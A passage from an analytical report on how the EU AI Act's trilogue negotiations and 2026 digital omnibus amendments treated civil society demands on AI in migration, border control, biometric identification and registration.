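*Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), sent by twelve organisations from the civil society coalition on 23 October, urged Benifei and Tudorache to defend Parliament's position in the trilogue the following day. The signatories included EDRi, Access Now and the Border Violence Monitoring Network, but not PICUM. The organisations were now asking for less and no longer mentioned the two migration bans. This was realistic, since the rapporteurs could hardly defend amendments that Parliament had not adopted.

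Leaks gave campaigners some idea of what the governments were considering. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, an analysis written during the talks, cites Council documents that included an option to ban emotion recognition only at work and in education. Amnesty called this a "bizarre limitation", arguing that the technology violates dignity and equality wherever authorities use it.

On 29 November, the organisations wrote directly to the governments in the civil society coalition's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), asking for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces and no arbitrary exemptions for migration control. The letter lists 15 signatories, including PICUM, while EDRi's notice of the same title gives 16. But Spain had finished consulting the governments on 23 November and had dropped the wider ban on emotion recognition from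 its proposal by the next day. Ambassadors were already discussing that proposal when the letter arrived, and they approved the mandate two days later.

### The last session and the leaked text

The final trilogue began at about 3:30 p.m. on 6 December. After 22 hours, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, suspended it until the morning of 8 December. By then negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT, but not on the bans. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position almost in full. An official present told Maggiore and her colleagues that the talks had reached the bans only at 6 a.m., when everyone was exhausted.

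As the talks resumed, PICUM and others published the civil society coalition's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), under the heading "Do not trade away our rights!". One version lists 55 organisations and 26 individuals, while Amnesty International's lists 70 and 34. The signatories accused governments of trying to preserve AI lie detectors in policing and migration, and of exempting both fields from transparency rules. They were right about the governments' aims, but the Council had agreed its mandate a week earlier, so the letter could now help only by strengthening the resolve of Parliament's negotiators.

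A text that the Council presented during the session shows what they were facing. Henning published it in *The Member States' Wish List* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. It is headed "final deal", but Henning describes it as a set of Council proposals. Many entries are labelled with their status, and those without a label are best read as what the Council was still asking for.

Several points that mattered to the coalition were labelled "draft agreement". Two people generally had to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acted on it, but police, migration, border and asylum authorities would be exempt where EU or national law considered this requirement disproportionate. The September statement had asked negotiators to reject this exemption, so the coalition had apparently lost the point before the last round of bargaining. Negotiators had also provisionally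 agreed to treat assessments of irregular-migration risk as high-risk and to keep sensitive operational data out of some reports.

The high-risk entry for emotion recognition carries the same label. Parliament had wanted both a ban and high-risk status for any uses that remained legal, so the label does not prove that it had given up the ban.

The non-public register was a Commission compromise. It was worse than Parliament's version for anyone trying to find out which systems a border agency used, but better than the Council's original exemption because supervisors would have a record. The Commission also worded the entry on detecting and identifying people in migration control, basing it on Parliament's text. The entry excluded only the checking of travel documents, a narrower exception than Spain had suggested in October. The list left out forecasting tools, as Spain had proposed.

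The ban on emotion recognition only at work and in education had no label, so it was still a Council demand. The text would also have deleted the separate high-risk entry for polygraphs in migration, on the grounds that the general entry on emotion recognition covered them. A lie detector that did not count as emotion recognition might then have been left off the high-risk list. The ban on live facial recognition again applied only to law enforcement, so it did not cover border guards checking migration status.

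The national-security clause, also unlabelled, was softer than the Council's 2022 version in one respect. It excluded military and defence systems outright, but for national security it provided only that the Act would not affect member states' competences. But this would apply "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, which could include a private contractor. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that this conflicts with EU court rulings of 2020 and 2022. In those cases the court held that companies working on national security remain subject to EU law and that states must justify relying on the exception.

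### Divisions in Parliament's team

Parliament's negotiators were divided over these demands. Henning, citing the news site Euractiv, writes that Tudorache supported them at least for a time. Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain, also supported them. Henning thinks she wanted the Spanish presidency to be able to present a successful compromise. Benifei, from the same political group, opposed the demands.

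But Benifei was also prepared to bargain. On 15 November he said that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights but also that "we feel the urgency", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December 'trilogue'* reported that leading MEPs made a counter-proposal on law enforcement around then. Just before the last trilogue, Benifei told an event organised by Eunews that Parliament would have to allow some of the Council's exceptions in return for independent supervision, so that the state did not check itself. Such supervision would not have met the coalition's demand for a ban on border lie detectors.

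The team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions than the Council wanted. Breton said afterwards that negotiators had spent a lot of time balancing AI's usefulness to law enforcement against fundamental rights (European Commission, 2023).

### Why outside pressure had less effect

In Parliament, the coalition could lobby members whose amendments and votes were public. The minutes of meetings between member states' ambassadors were confidential, and Investigate Europe did not publish its findings from them until January 2025. In November 2023, a Greek migrants' rights group would therefore have had trouble learning what its own government was demanding for border zones, let alone campaigning against it at home.

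Negotiating the topics as a package probably weakened the coalition further. The Council of the EU's note of 28 November lists twelve topics for the fifth trilogue, including foundation models and governance as well as the bans and police exceptions. Parliament could therefore concede on borders in exchange for gains on other topics. It is unknown whether it did so, although Spain had openly linked the rights assessment to the bans and police exceptions.

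Secrecy may still have mattered less than the governments' own convictions. Ministers had adopted their 2022 position unanimously and in the open. France was also promoting AI surveillance publicly, and in May 2023 its constitutional court approved AI-powered video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. Public trilogues might have embarrassed some governments over particular demands, but there is little sign that they would have produced a Council majority for banning emotion recognition at borders.

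When Spain asked governments to make concessions, it usually argued that Parliament would not sign without them. The coalition's influence over the Council therefore depended on what Parliament's negotiators would hold out for. Journalists covering the December talks described fights over facial recognition, biometric categorisation and police powers, and hardly mentioned migration. This suggests that the border part of the emotion-recognition ban was one of the easier things for Parliament to give up. The negotiators did not publish their priorities, so this is an inference from the press coverage.

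## The final law measured against the demands

Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act on the night of 8 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The AI Act's articles and annexes create the legal duties. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret those duties but cannot add a ban that the articles leave out. Being on the high-risk list does not make a tool lawful.

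| Demand of December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban forecasting used to stop people | No ban | No ban |
| Ban risk assessment and profiling of people on the move | Ban on predicting offences; migration risk scores high-risk | Narrower ban, Article 5(1)(d); migration risk scores high-risk, Annex III, 7(b) |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned in border management, policing, work and education | Banned in work and education, Article 5(1)(f); otherwise high-risk, Annex III, 1(c) and 7(a) |
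| Ban biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive or protected traits | Banned for a short list of traits, Article 5(1)(g) |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders and detention sites | Live use banned in public spaces | Live police use in public spaces banned, with exceptions, Article 5(1)(h); border use high-risk, Annex III, 7(d) |
| Make close-range biometric identification high-risk | Yes | In migration control, Annex III, 7(d) |
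| Make border surveillance high-risk | Yes | If it detects or identifies people, Annex III, 7(d) |
| Make forecasting of migration high-risk | Yes | No |
| Same rules for EU migration databases | Four years to comply | End of 2030, Article 111(1) |
| Public register of all AI in migration | High-risk systems only | Non-public section, Article 49(4) |
| Explanation, complaint, remedy, representation | All four in some form | Complaint and explanation, Articles 85 and 86 |
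| Published rights impact assessments | Yes, for public authorities | Assessment, Article 27; no publication for migration uses |

### Reactions to the deal

EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) came out the day after the deal, before the technical drafts were available. Sarah Chander called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi acknowledged some gains, including a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment and narrower exceptions for live facial recognition than governments had wanted. But it called the ban on emotion recognition illogical because it covered work and education but not policing and migration, where EDRi considered the technology most harmful.

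The negotiators defended the final law as balanced. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who led the Council's side, said it promoted innovation while respecting citizens' fundamental rights. The Council said law enforcement needed special rules to keep sensitive operational data confidential. Benifei said Parliament's persistence had kept rights and freedoms at the centre of the law.

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition published *A dangerous precedent* (2024) on the day of Parliament's final vote. Fifteen organisations, including PICUM, and three academics signed it. The statement mainly criticised the Act for creating a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national-security authorities. It also objected that European companies could still export systems banned in the EU. In EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024), Chris Jones of Statewatch placed the Act in a longer history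 of governments and EU agencies violating the rights of migrants and refugees.

### The bans and the border

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition said that the Act's prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context", which is correct for emotion recognition. The ban on it, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers AI that infers emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Border guards may therefore use such software on travellers if other law allows it, although their employer may not use it on them.

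Lie detectors at least stayed on the high-risk list. The Council's text in the December talks would have deleted the separate entry for polygraphs in migration, but the EU AI Act's *Annex III* kept it as point 7(a). A supplier therefore cannot avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that lie detection is not emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of guidance for suppliers and authorities, gives two examples. One is software that analyses a traveller's speech and behaviour during an airport interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator. The other analyses the voices of visa applicants at a consulate. A successor to iBorderCtrl would fit the first description closely. Its makers would have to show an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum.

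The final ban on predicting crime is narrower than Parliament's version. It covers only criminal offences, while Parliament had included administrative ones, and only predictions based solely on profiling or on a person's traits. Point 7(b) of Annex III lists AI that assesses "a risk of irregular migration" as high-risk. The European Commission puts in this category a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies. Such a system is close to the discriminatory profiling that the coalition wanted banned. In the Commission's view, it could be illegal under the separate ban on social scoring, but only if it amounts to a general scoring of people's behaviour over time and across contexts. EU anti-discrimination law still applies to it, but someone would have to bring a case.

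PICUM had also hoped that Parliament's ban on biometric categorisation would cover software that checks an asylum seeker's dialect. The final ban applies to inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include nationality or region of origin. The Commission lists speech analysis that suggests where an applicant comes from among the high-risk systems that help decide asylum claims.

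The Act returned to a ban, with exceptions, on law-enforcement use of live facial recognition. Under Recital 19, publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control", as Greece had requested in November 2023.

Even so, the coalition's sentence was too broad. It was right about the practices the coalition had campaigned against, but Article 5 contains no general exemption for border agencies. They may not build a face database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, for example, and the Commission's guidance accepts that the bans on social scoring and crime prediction could apply to a migration tool.

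### Biometric identification, surveillance and forecasting

The March 2024 statement also criticised the high-risk list for leaving out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners" and forecasting tools. The criticism about biometric systems and fingerprint scanners is hard to reconcile with point 7(d), which covers AI used in migration, asylum or border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons" and excludes only the verification of travel documents. The European Commission gives live facial recognition at a border crossing as an example of a covered use. A fingerprint scanner that uses AI to search a database for an undocumented person's identity would also seem to qualify, if officers use it for migration control.

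The complaint is stronger for ordinary policing. Outside migration, the high-risk list covers biometric identification only if it is remote, and it excludes one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be. A handheld scanner used in a street stop is not remote, and the entries for law enforcement do not mention it. The high-risk duties may therefore not apply when police scan someone suspected of theft, though they would apply if police used the same device to check immigration status. PICUM's concern about discriminatory stops covered both situations.

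Border surveillance is the clearest case in which the coalition got the classification it had requested. The Commission's examples under point 7(d) include towers, drones and satellite services that detect people and prompt a patrol to respond, as well as systems that track people in detention areas. Surveillance on the high seas also counts. A system that finds people in distress is exempt if it sends its results only to rescue coordinators. The exemption preserves a use of drones that the Border Violence Monitoring Network had not wanted to ban, but it makes the classification depend on the system's intended purpose. High-risk status regulates how well a system works and who supervises it, but does not stop a patrol from using an accurate alert to carry out a pushback.

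The final law dropped forecasting tools from the list of high-risk systems. The Commission confirms that software which predicts migration flows from aggregate data, without identifying anyone, falls outside point 7(b). No other entry covers it, so the Act's duties on testing, registration and impact assessment do not apply. They do apply if an agency uses group statistics to flag individuals. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple rule-based program then applies them to named travellers. The combination is high-risk, although neither part would be on its own.

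That reasoning protects people whom a system singles out. It does not address the coalition's objection to forecasts, since patrols can stop a boat without identifying anyone on it. The Act addresses such conduct only in Recital 60, under which authorities should in no circumstances use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe the rule against returning people to danger. That rule already binds governments under other law, and the recital adds no penalty and no duty to disclose the forecasts.

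### The register and the rights of affected people

The charge that the Act creates a parallel legal framework rests largely on its registration rules. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 49* requires suppliers and public authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Entries on migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and designated national supervisors can see. The coalition accurately described this as an exemption from the public register, but did not mention that the authorities must still register.

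Suppliers and authorities must enter only limited information about police and migration systems. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the registration form and marks the fields that do not apply to these systems. Suppliers give the system's name and purpose but leave out the description of its data and operating logic, the copies of certificates and the instructions for use. Authorities identify themselves and the system but do not summarise its effect on fundamental rights. A supervisor can therefore learn from the register that a border agency uses a given product, but would have to ask for most of the information needed to assess it.

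The coalition concluded that affected people, journalists and civil society would find it "impossible" to know where authorities use AI. Journalists and organisations do lose the one central list, but the claim goes too far for affected people. Article 26 requires an authority to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, subject to exceptions in other law. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a supervisory body, so PICUM could file a complaint in its own name. But the Act omits the separate right to a judicial remedy that Parliament wanted, and it provides for collective actions only through a consumer protection directive, which is of little use to someone challenging a border guard.

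Supervision is also more independent than the phrase "parallel framework" suggests. Article 74(8) gives it to data-protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. Benifei had sought this kind of concession in return for accepting some of the Council's exceptions. The main requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight apply to migration systems as they do to others, but migration authorities face much weaker public scrutiny. The differences are that their register is secret, their databases have a longer transition, and the rule that two people confirm a remote biometric match may be waived.

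### National security

Article 2(3) contains two exclusions, both unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current law. The Act does not affect member states' competences for national security, whatever type of entity carries out the work. It also does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council's text from the December talks had limited this second exclusion to military and defence uses, so the final wording gave governments a broader exclusion.

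The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition called the national security exemption "in essence a blanket exemption" that could in theory reach any matter of migration or policing. The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, which weighs against that reading. Under Recital 24, a system that also serves law enforcement or civilian purposes falls under the Act. Most border systems do routine identity and visa checks. The coalition's concern is stronger in practice than in law, because the Act has no procedure for testing a government's claim that a system serves only national security, and an outsider who cannot consult the register would struggle to learn that the claim had been made.

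### The databases in dates

Parliament's four-year deadline for AI in the EU migration databases would have fallen on 1 August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force. Article 111 of the EU AI Act sets the deadline at 31 December 2030, two years and five months later.

The adopted article also delays compliance for more systems. Parliament's four-year grace period applied only to components already in service when the Act entered into force, while the final version covers any component put into service before 2 August 2027. Under Parliament's text, an AI risk-profiling tool added to ETIAS in March 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but under the adopted Act it could run for three years and nine months before it had to comply.

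For the coalition, Article 111 was still an improvement on the Commission's proposal, which set no final deadline for existing components. The coalition said that the databases "will not have to be compliant" until 2030. This is correct for the high-risk duties but not for the prohibitions in Article 5, which Article 111 expressly leaves unaffected. An analysis on Verfassungsblog gives 2031 as the date a ban takes effect for law-enforcement use of the databases, which is hard to reconcile with that wording.

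### The Commission's guidelines

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published its guidelines on them, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. They could clarify the ban on emotion recognition but could not extend it to borders, because Article 5 names only workplaces and education. The Commission gives lie detectors at airports and consulates as examples of high-risk systems, which confirms that it regards them as outside the ban.

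A second set of guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), matters more for migration because it determines which systems carry any duties. The Commission opened the draft for consultation in May 2026. Suppliers can avoid high-risk status for tools that do only narrow or preparatory work. The Commission's migration examples include transcribing asylum interviews and checking that a visa form is complete. The exception does not cover software that assesses whether a statement is credible or flags a traveller for further checks.

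### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have deleted Article 49(2), which requires suppliers to register a system even if they have concluded that it is not high-risk. In February 2026, sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed the deletion in EDRi's *AI Omnibus*. Without that duty, a supplier could decide that its own system was exempt from the high-risk rules, and supervisors would find no entry for it in the register.

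The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, kept the registration duty but requires less information from suppliers. They no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) had objected to both omissions in April. For migration systems, only the list of countries is a new loss, because their suppliers never had to register their reasons. The non-public section did not change.

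The delay is more important. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III by sixteen months, on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. As of December 2026, the timetable for migration is as follows:

- The original prohibitions already apply, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.
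- New high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027.
- High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant change to their design brings the duties forward.
- Components of the EU migration databases keep their deadline of 31 December 2030.

The postponement also means that more systems count as older ones, which have until 2030 to comply. An agency that introduces a new risk-scoring system in January 2027 would originally have had to comply at once, but now has more than three and a half years. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit before December 2027, identical units sold later get the same grace period.

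The duty to register under Article 49 formally applies already, because the omnibus did not postpone the section that contains it. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so the duty has little practical effect before then.

Legislators also amended the list of bans to add AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, both banned since 2 December 2026. They added none of the migration practices on the coalition's list.

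Members of #ProtectNotSurveil still opposed the omnibus after negotiators agreed the text on 7 May 2026. Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, all coalition members, joined four other organisations in urging Parliament and the governments to reject it. PICUM did not sign. The organisations argued that the omnibus weakened the Act and made it normal to reopen hard-won fundamental-rights protections. In April, EDRi had called for the Act's transparency requirements to be restored in full, but even those would have kept the register of migration systems closed to the public.
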